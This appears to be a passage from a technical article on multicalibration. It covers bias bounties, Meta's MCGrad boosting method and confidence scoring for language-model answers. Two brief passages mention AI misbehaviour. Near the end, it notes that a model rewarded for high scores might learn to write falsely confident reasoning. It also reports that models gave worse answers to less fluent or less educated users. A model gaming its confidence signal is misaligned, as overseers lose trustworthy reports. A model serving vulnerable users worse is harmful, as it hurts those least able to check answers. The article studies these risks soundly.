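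The team found its last group by training a classifier on the model's mistakes. The group made up 0.09% of the population, and its error fell from 56% to 32%. Those rates are consistent with a group of as few as 25 people, with 14 mistakes before the repair and 8 after. The class did not use the safeguards for reused data, so this gain may have been luck. By the formula above, certifying such a small repair among a million submissions would take tens of trillions of records.

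*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial held in 2023. Over about a month, 139 students in 45 teams predicted people's incomes from 485,906 census records. Each submission went to both the team's own model and a shared model, which started from a fairly accurate one built by the course staff. The shared model accepted 20 of the 6,914 submissions, from eleven teams.

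| Root mean squared error | Shared model | Best team's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records used to judge submissions | $16,900 | $16,948 | $48 |
| Fresh test records | $17,010 | $17,012 | $2 |

(The paper labels the figures "squared error", but with incomes of up to $100,000 they only make sense as the square root of that error.) The shared model beat every team's own model, as the theory would suggest, but only slightly. Its lead almost vanished on fresh records, as one would expect if some of the accepted updates had fitted quirks of the records used for judging. The organisers also announced how much each accepted update had reduced the error, so the students learned more than whether an update had been accepted.

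### Who reports the unlisted groups

These trials show that a bounty can find groups missing from a developer's list. It is less clear whether a bounty would find the people who most need help, because somebody has to notice the harm, describe the group using recorded features, obtain data with outcomes and train a better model.

The students in 2023 mostly looked at familiar categories. Of the submissions that used sex to define a group, 96% picked out women, and 39% of those that used race picked out African Americans. Many students expected the model to be less accurate for groups with low pay, but a model can predict low pay accurately. Twenty-two teams submitted a total of 95 groups based on hearing difficulty, and every one selected people without it, who make up about 98% of the population. The students may have misread the census coding, in which 1 means "yes" and 2 means "no". Someone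 reporting a problem that affected them personally would probably have noticed the mistake.

Real bounties have had similar trouble attracting the people affected. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes launched between 2021 and 2024, all run by US organisations. Four were open to the public, but most of the known winners had quantitative backgrounds. Twitter's contest gave more points for harms that affected more users, which critics said would discourage people from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. Paying in proportion to mass times Δ creates the same incentive. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives also worried that reporting a harm could force people to reveal their identity.

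Reporting a bias is easier when people do not have to submit a better model. A 2024 contest run by the US Department of Defense asked people to find biases in a chatbot's answers and required no coding. The winner, a security professional, found discrimination against pregnant women. But such reports do not include a repair, so the developer has to judge them and work out how to fix the model.

One reply to these worries is that software can submit groups too. Globus-Harris and colleagues train a model that can answer 0, answer 1 or defer to the current model. It gains a point for correcting a mistake, loses one for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and gets nothing for deferring. The people for whom it doesn't defer become the group g, and its answers for them become the model h. In tests on income data from 13 states, this search usually stopped within five rounds. The search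 didn't target the eleven demographic groups, but the resulting model's error on them averaged only 1.8 percentage points higher than when each group had its own submission, and was lower for five of them.

In the 2023 competition, the checker accepted 13.6% of automated submissions, compared with 25.8% of those that students devised by hand. These figures exclude a team that sent 3,137 brute-force submissions and accidentally blocked the queue for other teams. The automated submissions came from students' scripts in 2023, so their acceptance rate is weak evidence of what automated search could find now.

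Automated search can find harms that nobody has noticed, as long as they show up in the developer's records. But a bounty that relies on it covers only the groups that the search can find, like the audits and algorithms in earlier sections. People can add knowledge from outside the records, but the submission format makes poor use of it. The nonbinary traveller whom the airport scanner keeps flagging knows about the problem after a few trips, but cannot submit a rule g because the scanner's data do not record the relevant trait. The 2022 proposal acknowledges that it cannot correct for missing features or for a sample that leaves out typical members of a group.

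Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest an interface where people mark cases that the model got wrong, and software tries to learn from those cases both the group and a better model for it. People could take part without programming or collecting a dataset. If many attempts fail to improve the predictions for a group with high error, the developer has a reason to collect different features or more representative records, though outcomes in that group may simply be hard to predict.

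## Meta's correction of production models without a list of groups

A trained model may not need correcting. Ordinary training already lowers the loss, and every multicalibration correction lowers it further. Błasiok and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under idealised training, minimising the loss over neural networks of a suitable size gives multicalibration for every group that smaller networks can identify. Roughly, if a network's predictions were clearly wrong for such a group, a slightly larger network could correct them and achieve a lower loss.

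### The 2024 benchmark

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The groups were defined by combinations of features in the tabular data, by whether certain words appeared in the text, and, for the images, by labels that were not available to the model.

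They compared ordinary training with standard calibration and multicalibration. Standard calibration applies the same curve to everyone, using methods such as *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, or *isotonic regression*, which can fit any curve that never falls. For multicalibration, they used either the 2018 algorithm or a family of algorithms that Haghtalab and colleagues published in 2023. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

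The table shows results for MEPS, a survey of medical visits with about 11,000 records. Each number is the calibration error in the worst group, smoothed so that it does not depend on a choice of bins.

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | 2018 algorithm | 2023 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
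| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and they were also the closest to multicalibrated. Correcting them achieved little or made them worse. This main finding held on most of the tabular data. Multicalibration does help models that start out badly calibrated, like the last three, though standard calibration sometimes helps nearly as much, as it did for naive Bayes.

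The 2018 algorithm's best result was the same for all six models, which suggests that the winning setting used all the data for the correction and left none for training the model. Its yes/no answers were right 83.5% of the time, about as often as always answering "no" would have been, since about 83% of the people in the survey lack the outcome. Even with more balanced settings, records held back for the correction can't help train the model. On mortgage data, the setting with the lowest worst-group error lowered a neural network's accuracy by about 2 points.

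Large models gained more. The 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments on images and text. In the best case, on images of tissue samples, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and it did better than the 2018 algorithm for a language model that detected toxic comments, with an error of 0.032 against 0.043. Isotonic regression has no settings to tune, whereas trying all the settings of a multicalibration algorithm took an hour or two even for a small model. Hansen and colleagues therefore advised developers to try standard calibration first and check whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

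In 2024, multicalibration looked optional for a well-trained model on tabular data. However, the benchmark checked at most 20 groups per dataset, all listed in advance, so it did not show whether the same models were calibrated on other groups. Experiments in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that ordinary training often fails to produce multicalibration.

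### Features in place of groups

In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a method that Meta now uses on hundreds of production models. They give three reasons why companies had largely ignored multicalibration. Existing algorithms required engineers to write a membership rule for each group (such as "is an adult in the US"), slowed down as the number of groups grew, and could make a model less accurate. Many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered, and the right definitions can change with laws and company policies.

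The user gives MCGrad features, such as age and country, and it searches for badly predicted groups by itself. It uses *boosted decision trees*. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes/no questions and assigns a number to each final category, or *leaf*. Boosting trains many small trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers.

1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a validation part.
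2. Train a set of small trees (94 by default) on the training part. The trees can ask about each person's features and about the model's current prediction for that person.
3. Add the trees' output to the current prediction, then multiply the result by a constant, usually very close to 1, that gives the best fit.
4. Measure the *log loss* on the validation part. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the loss fell, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new predictions. Otherwise, discard the latest round.
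5. Retrain on all the data, using the number of rounds that worked best.

Step 3 adds in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so predictions stay between 0 and 1. For example, adding 0.4 turns a prediction of 50% into about 60%. If the first round doesn't lower the validation loss, MCGrad returns the original model.

### Why this approximates multicalibration

Suppose a tree splits people by whether they are under 30, whether they live in Brazil and whether their current prediction is above 0.2. One of its leaves then contains young people in Brazil with predictions above 0.2, which is the kind of patch that the 2018 algorithm checks. Unlike that algorithm, the trees find the patch while reducing the loss, and nobody has to list young people in Brazil as a group.

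Let p_old be the predictions before a round and p_new the predictions after it. If the trees have reduced the loss as far as they can, then

E[ h(x, p_old(x)) · (y − p_new(x)) ] = 0, for every tree h.

If this average were positive for some tree, adding a little more of that tree would lower the loss further, and if it were negative, subtracting a little would. For a tree that outputs 1 in one leaf and 0 elsewhere, the equation means the new predictions in that leaf are right on average.

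This is nearly multicalibration, but the leaf depends on the old predictions, while multicalibration concerns people who share a new prediction. The two match only when a round barely changes the predictions, so MCGrad repeats the process. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of eleven datasets. The full method used between 20 and 35 rounds on the four datasets where stopping after one round did the most harm.

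The default trees have at most five leaves, so each person is sorted by at most four yes/no conditions. One of these has to be about the prediction, which leaves three for traits. The argument therefore covers groups defined by up to three traits, such as young women in Brazil, but not every combination of four or more.

Trees can also find some overlaps that the 2018 algorithm misses because the errors cancel out within each listed group. A tree that splits the data by one group and then by the other can correct the overlap separately. But software grows trees one split at a time, choosing whichever split helps most at that step. If no single split helps, as when the outcome depends on whether an odd number of conditions are true, the search can miss a pattern that a small tree could express.

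### Limits on small leaves

Letting trees split on the current prediction creates a new way to overfit. If nobody with a very low prediction happens to have the outcome in the training data, a tree could push those predictions towards zero. To prevent this, Tax and colleagues require the sum of p(1 − p) over the people in a leaf to be at least 20. A leaf with predictions of about 1% therefore needs roughly 2,000 people. They also require at least 160 records in every leaf.

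These limits protect accuracy but make errors in small groups harder to correct. A group with 100 records can't have a leaf to itself, so its members get only corrections that they share with others. MCGrad also stops when the overall loss stops falling, even if some small group still has large errors. If a model predicts 50% for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, and the true rate is 60%, fixing the error lowers the overall log loss by only about 0.00002.

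### Results on public data

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on eleven public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million records. To measure multicalibration error, they found the range of predictions in each group where the total gap between predictions and outcomes was largest, then divided that gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. The error is the highest result in any group. Chance produces bigger gaps in small groups, so a 10-point gap in a group with 1% of the population counts about as much as a 1-point gap for everyone. The measure still favours large groups, but less than weighting by group mass does.

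On a large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced this error by 56.1% on average, and it had the lowest error on ten of the eleven datasets. The reduction was 11.9% for the 2025 tree method, 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2018 algorithm.

However, the 2018 algorithm and the 2025 method received fewer than 15 groups per dataset, and this test judged them on groups that nobody had told them about. On the listed groups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 51% for the 2025 method and 36% for the 2018 algorithm. The large difference between 56.1% and 1.4% therefore mostly reflects the cost of having to list groups. Results on census data about whether people had recently moved house make this clear:

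| Multicalibration error | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.1 | 52.4 |
| 2018 algorithm | 5.2 | 54.5 |
| 2025 tree method | 2.9 | 54.9 |
| MCGrad, given only membership of the listed groups | 2.4 | 55.2 |
| MCGrad, given all features | 3.2 | 5.9 |

When MCGrad was given only the list, it did slightly better on the listed groups but did not help the rest. This is some of the best evidence that protecting a few chosen groups does not also protect others.

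Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the 2024 benchmark, particularly on how competitive isotonic regression is, but the contradiction is only partial. The two studies share five datasets and use the same lists of groups. On two of the datasets, the medical survey and a set of credit card records, MCGrad did not improve the listed groups, with errors of about 3.3 and 2.2 both before and after. It improved them on the other three. The main new result concerns groups outside the lists, which the benchmark did not test. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) still cites the 2024 finding that standard calibration can beat holding data back for a multicalibration step.

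The starting model in these tests was logistic regression, which adds up the effects of separate features and misses most interactions between them. MCGrad lowered its log loss by 10.4% on average, but part of that gain probably comes from adding trees to a simple model, which would have helped even if the trees had not used the model's predictions as an input.

MCGrad's speed advantage does not depend on the starting model. It took about 20 microseconds per prediction regardless of the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, the 2018 algorithm took 5,019 microseconds and the 2025 method took 1,292, because both have to deal with every group. Five milliseconds per prediction can be too long for a web service that makes many predictions to build one page.

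### Results in production

Barlow and Titherington report that by May 2026, MCGrad was producing more than a million predictions per second at Meta. Tax and colleagues describe trials on two of the company's platforms.

On the first, called Looper, they compared 27 live models with versions corrected by MCGrad, in tests that randomly assigned live traffic to one version or the other. All 27 were boosted trees that already used Platt scaling, so this was a harder test than correcting logistic regression. The MCGrad versions did significantly better for 24 of the models, and those versions became the main production models.

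It also improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 24 of the 27 models. This is a measure of ranking that is high when a model gives its highest scores to the cases that really have the outcome. Exact figures are available for four models, where the measure rose by 1.4%, 6.4%, 23.9% and 33.4%. MCGrad can improve ranking because it gives different corrections to people who had the same score, whereas Platt scaling applies the same rising curve to everyone and so leaves their order unchanged.

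On the second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated models with and without MCGrad on test data, in two separate periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 120 | 65 |
| Share with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Log loss, 90th percentile | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Overall calibration error, 90th percentile | +7.6% | +26.2% |

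Log loss typically improved modestly, but the median model's overall calibration error fell by more than half in both periods. The last two rows show the threshold for the worst tenth of results. In the second period, a tenth of the models had calibration errors at least 26.2% higher with MCGrad than without it.

This seems to conflict with the promise that MCGrad will not harm a model. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes in setting up the data. In some cases the training and test records clearly came from different populations, and in others the engineers had weighted the training records but not the test records.

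That explanation is plausible, but the validation check prevents harm only if the validation records resemble the people the model will serve, and in practice they often won't. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad could make predictions worse if the relationship between features and outcomes changes after training.

The published production figures also measure accuracy, ranking and calibration across the whole population, not errors within groups. They are strong evidence that MCGrad is useful to Meta, but the evidence that it helps unlisted groups comes from the public datasets.

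### What is proved and what is measured

The original paper proves that extra rounds never raise the loss on the training data. It also proves that the multicalibration error is small if one more round would hardly change the predictions and the trees are close to the lowest loss they can reach. It does not prove that the changes in predictions ever become small.

Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) supply that missing step in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. If each round finds nearly the best combination of trees and the steps are small enough, the smallest change to the predictions over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. By this bound, cutting the error to a tenth could take a hundred times as many rounds. If each round's trees stay some distance from the best combination, part of the error may never go away.

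In experiments on five datasets, the changes often shrank much faster than 1/√T. Haimovich and colleagues can prove a faster rate only for learners that respond smoothly to the current prediction. Ordinary trees do not, because moving a prediction from 0.199 to 0.201 can put someone in a different leaf.

The results above concern the training data. For new people, Haimovich and colleagues prove an error bound of roughly (k/n)^(1/6), where n is the number of records and k is the number of trees the method can choose from. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about a million records for every possible tree, ignoring constant factors. This proof also assumes smooth learners, so it does not cover ordinary trees.

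In their measurements on new records, the error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 records, and after about six rounds on the two with more than 20,000. Further rounds kept lowering the error on the training data but could raise it on new records, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. Stopping early is therefore essential, but developers cannot yet use the theory to determine exactly when to stop.

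Nobody has proved that a model corrected by MCGrad in production is multicalibrated for new users. A developer worried about a particular group should measure the model's error on that group using fresh records.

### Who decides which features count

Meta has released the method as an open-source package, MCGrad, which it promotes with the line "Pass features, not segments." Users supply the predictions, the true outcomes and a list of feature columns. An engineer must still decide whether to include age, sex and country, but no longer has to identify young women in Brazil as a group that needs protection.

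This is an easier decision, and it covers groups that the engineer would never have thought of. But if country is not among the features, MCGrad can find errors among Brazilians only through related features, such as language. Including the trait itself gives a better guarantee. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which applies multicalibration to language models that grade answers, proves that including a trait as a feature removes two sources of error from the bound on bias for the group defined by that trait.

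The trait must also be available whenever the model makes a prediction. In the 2024 image experiments, the groups came from labels that the model was not given, and MCGrad could use such labels only if somebody supplied them for every new image. MCGrad works only for yes/no outcomes so far, and Tax and colleagues did not test it on text or images.

Choosing features instead of groups also leaves the training process to determine which groups take priority. Among the groups that the features can define, the trees correct whichever errors reduce the overall loss most, and these tend to be in large groups. A company with a particular duty to a small group can add membership in that group as a feature, but should also check the model's results for the group, because the trees may never use the feature.

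### Estimating how common something is

Some people use a classifier only to estimate a proportion, such as the share of posts on a platform that are hostile or the share of people who are infected with a disease. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) use multicalibration for this problem in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*.

Analysts usually measure a classifier's error rates on labelled data and adjust for them. Suppose a language model detects 90% of hostile posts that are plainly worded and 50% of those that are sarcastic, and never flags a harmless post. In the labelled data, half of the hostile posts are sarcastic, so the model detects 70% overall, and an analyst divides the share of flagged posts by 0.7 to estimate the share that are hostile. In another country, 20% of posts are hostile and nine tenths of those are sarcastic. The model detects only 54% of the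 hostile posts there and flags 10.8% of all posts. The analyst therefore estimates that 15.4% of posts are hostile, well below the true 20%.

Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that every such method assumes that something stays the same between the labelled data and the new population. Linder and colleagues show that error rates change under *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the chance of the outcome for each kind of case does not. Ordinary calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half of the labelled posts are about elections, and 50% of those are hostile, compared with 10% of the others. A model that gives every post a probability of 30% is calibrated. If 80% of posts in a new country are about elections, the true share of hostile posts is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, but the model's average prediction is still 30%. A model that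 is multicalibrated for topic predicts 50% for election posts and 10% for the others, so its average in the new country is 42%.

To see why this works in general, let w(x) be the number of times more common cases like x are in the new population than in the labelled one. Then

true share − estimated share = E[ w(x) · (y − p(x)) ],

where the average is over the labelled population. In the example, w is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for election posts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the rest, so for the model that always predicts 30% the error is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points.

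If w is a weighted sum of groups in the family, the error is a weighted sum of the average errors in those groups, and multicalibration keeps these small. For a simple total, multiaccuracy would be enough. The analyst doesn't need to know w, so one predictor can serve many populations, including some that nobody considered during training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration itself also carries over to the new population under suitable conditions.

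In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew as the populations became more different, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two real applications, one estimating employment in different US states and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

They add that the labelled data should cover the main ways in which the populations might differ. For example, if election posts make up 1% of the labelled data and half of the posts in the new country, w is 50 for those posts. A 5-point error on them barely affects the labelled average but shifts the new estimate by 2.5 points. If election posts are also more often hostile in the new country, say 60% of the time instead of 50%, the shift is no longer a covariate shift, and the analyst will need new labels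 from that country.

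## Confidence scores for language model answers

A confidence score is the predicted probability that a language model's answer is correct. To multicalibrate it, a developer uses groups of question-and-answer pairs, such as those about medicine, instead of groups of people.

Language models can state their confidence as a score, but a simple correction will not make those scores reliable. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models said they were 88% sure and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every score would fix that average but make the scores worse on easy questions, where the models were already underconfident. The overconfidence came from hard questions, such as guessing a person's age at death to within a year, where the models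 gave themselves a 34% chance of success and the true chance was about 10%.

A developer can also get a score by asking the model in a separate prompt whether its answer is correct, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to the words "True" and "False". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Multicalibration can start from either kind of score.

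### Groups made from the questions

Census data already has columns for the features that define groups, but a prompt is only text, so somebody has to create those features. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to do this in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*.

One way to group prompts is clustering. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, and a statistical procedure then finds clusters of nearby prompts. Another way is self-annotation, in which a language model answers yes/no questions about the prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. In the experiments, the model instead picked categories from a list that a language model had drawn up. People can understand these groups more easily than clusters, but labelling each new prompt takes extra computing time.

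Detommaso and colleagues tested both on six question-answering datasets and four open models, using 80% of each dataset to fit the corrections. The 2018 patching algorithm did worse than plain calibration on all six datasets, because many patches contained too few answers and the algorithm fitted noise. They made three changes:

- Each patch contains all the answers in a group that score above or below some threshold, instead of only those with one particular score.
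- The correction is a fitted curve instead of a constant shift.
- The algorithm stops when the error on separate validation data stops falling, or when the next patch is too small.

The improved algorithm usually beat plain calibration, but it never reduced squared error by more than 2% compared with the better of two plain methods. On the MathQA dataset, nearly all the methods had a squared error of 0.173 and made correct yes/no judgements 78% of the time, the same results as giving every answer the same score. These scores were calibrated, but they seem to have carried almost no information about which answers were right.

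The differences within topics were larger. The next table shows the typical gap between score and accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the 16 topics in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. This gap is the square root of the squared calibration error that Detommaso and colleagues report. Plain binning replaces each score with the accuracy of all answers with similar scores.

| Topic | Original score | Plain binning | Plain fitted curve | Improved algorithm |
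|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| Security | 39 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Religion | 30 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The improved algorithm had the smallest error of any method in 10 of the 16 topics. It beat the plain fitted curve in all 16, though often by very little. On this evidence, a developer who has only topic groups should try a plain fitted curve first, as Hansen and colleagues advised for other kinds of model.

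### Biographies of little-known people

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, scored each claim separately. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a dataset built from Google searches. Another language model split the biographies into claims and checked them.

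The groups were based on attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. These included the person's sex and nationality, whether they played professional sport, and how many facts Wikidata listed about them. Using the attributes singly and in pairs gave 77 overlapping groups.

One of the three starting scores was self-consistency, which is the share of extra biographies of the same person that repeat the claim. These are the typical gaps for Llama 2 with that score, again in percentage points:

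| Method | Uses groups | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | No | 57 | 65 |
| Binning | No | 9.4 | 28 |
| 2018 algorithm | Yes | 1.9 | 12 |
| Platt scaling | No | 1.5 | 24 |
| Platt scaling with a term for each group | Yes | 1.2 | 8 |

Platt scaling looks almost perfect on all claims together but is off by 24 percentage points in its worst group. Liu and Wu describe the worst group's error as 263 times the overall error, but that ratio compares squared errors. In percentage points, the worst group's error is about 16 times the overall error.

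The worst group was people from Europe or the Middle East with few facts listed on Wikidata. For both models, the five groups that gained most from the group-based methods all consisted of people with few listed facts, who probably appear less often in the models' training text. A developer who checked only sex and nationality would have missed the main pattern.

The last method in the table adds a term for each group to the Platt scaling formula. In theory this guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it had the lowest worst-group error for both models and all three starting scores. It estimates one number per group instead of one per patch, so it is probably less likely to fit noise. Using the groups also reduced the average squared error over all claims from 0.152 to 0.143.

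Liu and Wu also tried to guarantee that whole biographies were correct. *Conformal prediction* here deletes claims that score below a threshold, which is chosen so that all the remaining claims are correct with a set probability, such as 90%. The standard methods met the target across all biographies but missed it by up to 10 points in the average group. Taking groups into account helped, though less than it did for single claims. For Mistral biographies of people with few Wikidata facts, it reduced one method's error from 6.6 points to 1.2, while the error grew slightly for a few other groups.

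### Groups made from the model's reasoning

Topic groups can also hide opposing errors. Fedorova and colleagues look for these in the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer the questions. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes/no questions about it, such as whether Qwen3-8B treated at least two answers as plausible, retracted an earlier claim, or checked a step by a second method. Each question defines a group, and the groups overlap with each other and with topic groups made by clustering.

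One example uses MMLU questions about computer security. The table covers answers that a predictor multicalibrated only for topics scored between 70% and 80%. The paper gives the size of one group as 53, and the percentages imply about 34 for the other.

| Reasoning | Answers | Mean score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed several plausible answers | about 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
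| All | about 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The score looks accurate for the topic as a whole, but it is about 26 points too high for the first group and 14 too low for the second. The groups are small and the example was presumably chosen because it is striking, but a 41-point difference in accuracy is too large for chance alone to explain.

A provider that hides any answer with a score below 70% would show all 87 answers if it used topic groups alone, and about 22 of them would be wrong. If the scores matched the accuracy of each group, it would show only the 53, about five of them wrong, but it would also hide about 17 correct answers.

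Fedorova and colleagues then compared the groups on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two benchmarks of questions with short factual answers, TriviaQA and PopQA. The middle columns show the squared error between score and outcome on answers not used for fitting.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B's accuracy | Plain calibration | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both | Gain of both over topics |
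|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the reasoning groups alone reduced the error almost as much as the reasoning and topic groups together. On PopQA, however, the topic groups alone reduced the error more than the reasoning groups alone.

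The reasoning groups also improved calibration across topics, even though the algorithm was never given the topics. On MMLU, the squared calibration error in the worst topic was 0.061 with plain calibration and 0.029 with the reasoning groups, which is as good as using the topic groups themselves. This is probably because the errors follow a similar pattern in many subjects. In six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues examined, plain calibration gave scores that were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not, so correcting for expressed uncertainty helps in all six.

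This worked less well on PopQA, where reasoning groups cut the worst topic's error from 0.436 to 0.192, while topic groups cut it to 0.090. A provider that needs reliable scores for medical questions should therefore still include medicine as a group.

Much of the gain doesn't require a second model. Fedorova and colleagues also grouped answers by the length of the reasoning and by how often it used phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Combining these groups with topics reduced the error on MMLU-Pro from 0.163 to 0.148, compared with 0.139 for the ten questions.

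The method was also extended to predicting whether a response is unsafe, using a dataset with human safety labels. Adding the ten reasoning groups to the topic groups only reduced the squared error from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety reasoning reduced it to 0.102. Groups that help predict factual errors therefore do not necessarily help with another task.

### When another group helps

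Fedorova and colleagues show that adding groups does not always help, even though each correction reduces the squared error. They consider an algorithm that always makes the correction with the largest gain. An extra group can improve the final predictor only if the algorithm uses it, which happens only if the group offers a larger gain than any of the original groups at some step, or is still miscalibrated when the algorithm has finished with them.

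But meeting this condition is not enough. The table adapts one of their examples, with invented subjects and a tolerance of zero. The three kinds of question are equally common, and the original family has one group, which contains the arithmetic and citation questions. The squared error is measured against the true rates.

| | Arithmetic | Citations | Trivia | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
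| True rate of correct answers | 100% | 0% | 60% | |
| Original score | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.48 |
| After correction with the original group | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.053 |
| With an extra group for trivia | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| With an extra group for all questions | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.167 |

With only the original group, the algorithm can separate arithmetic from citations because their scores differ, but it cannot correct the scores for trivia. Adding a group for trivia lets it do so. Adding a group for all questions makes the result worse, because the largest gain then comes from correcting every question with a score of 20%, which includes both arithmetic and trivia. Their true average is 80%, so the algorithm gives both a score of 80%, which citations already have. After that, neither group nor score distinguishes arithmetic from citations, and both end up at 50%.

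Each correction reduced the error, but the first one removed a difference that the algorithm needed later. The harmful group had seemed safe to add, since it only required ordinary calibration over all questions. Developers therefore have to test a new group on fresh data, as Fedorova and colleagues did.

### Searching for regions that nobody named

Topics and questions about reasoning both reflect somebody's idea of where errors might lie. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for errors without listing groups in advance. They train a small network to place inputs close together when the language model's confidence is wrong in the same direction, then average the errors in each neighbourhood. A penalty on very small neighbourhoods keeps the network from isolating single examples and fitting noise.

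The evaluation covered 12 language models that had not yet had chat training, each on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 6 points higher than the overall error. Those regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. Isotonic regression and a similar method improved calibration overall but often worsened it on inputs where a model was already well calibrated. In several model families, larger models had more uneven errors, so greater capability may not remove the problem.

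The search can reveal a region that should be its own group, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present it as a diagnostic tool, not a guarantee.

### What a calibrated score cannot do

Correcting the confidence scores does not change the answers, so Qwen3-8B still gets 79% of the PopQA questions wrong. The provider can separately decide to add a warning, withhold the answer or send the question to a stronger system.

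The score also depends on the questions used to fit it. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the topic-based corrections on MMLU and applied them to PopQA, the squared error rose from 0.382 for the uncorrected score to 0.468. Adding the reasoning groups reduced it to 0.259, but fitting on PopQA itself gave 0.109. In all twelve pairings of benchmarks, adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the transfer, and fitting on the target benchmark was better still. A provider therefore needs labelled answers to the kinds of question its users ask.

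Another limit is that a model, Gemma, assigns the group labels, so the guarantee covers reasoning that Gemma labels as uncertain, whether or not a person would agree. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that no existing method could guarantee multicalibration for the true groups when their labels are missing. Poor labels also reduce the benefit. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, assigned the labels, the gain over topic groups on MMLU fell from about 11% to 2%.

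The reasoning need not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as its visible features correlate with errors. That correlation could disappear if a developer rewarded the model for high scores, since the model might learn to write confident reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this by never using the scores in training.

Finally, scores that are calibrated for groups of questions may not be calibrated for groups of users. Liu and Wu's groups include biographies of women, for example, but calibration on those biographies doesn't show how well the scores work for women who use the model. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that three leading models of the time gave worse answers to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the US. Suppose that medical answers with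 a score of 80% are right 84% of the time for fluent speakers, who ask four fifths of the questions, and 64% of the time for everyone else. The score is then perfectly calibrated for medical questions overall, but 16 points too high for the less fluent speakers, who may find it hardest to check the answer elsewhere.

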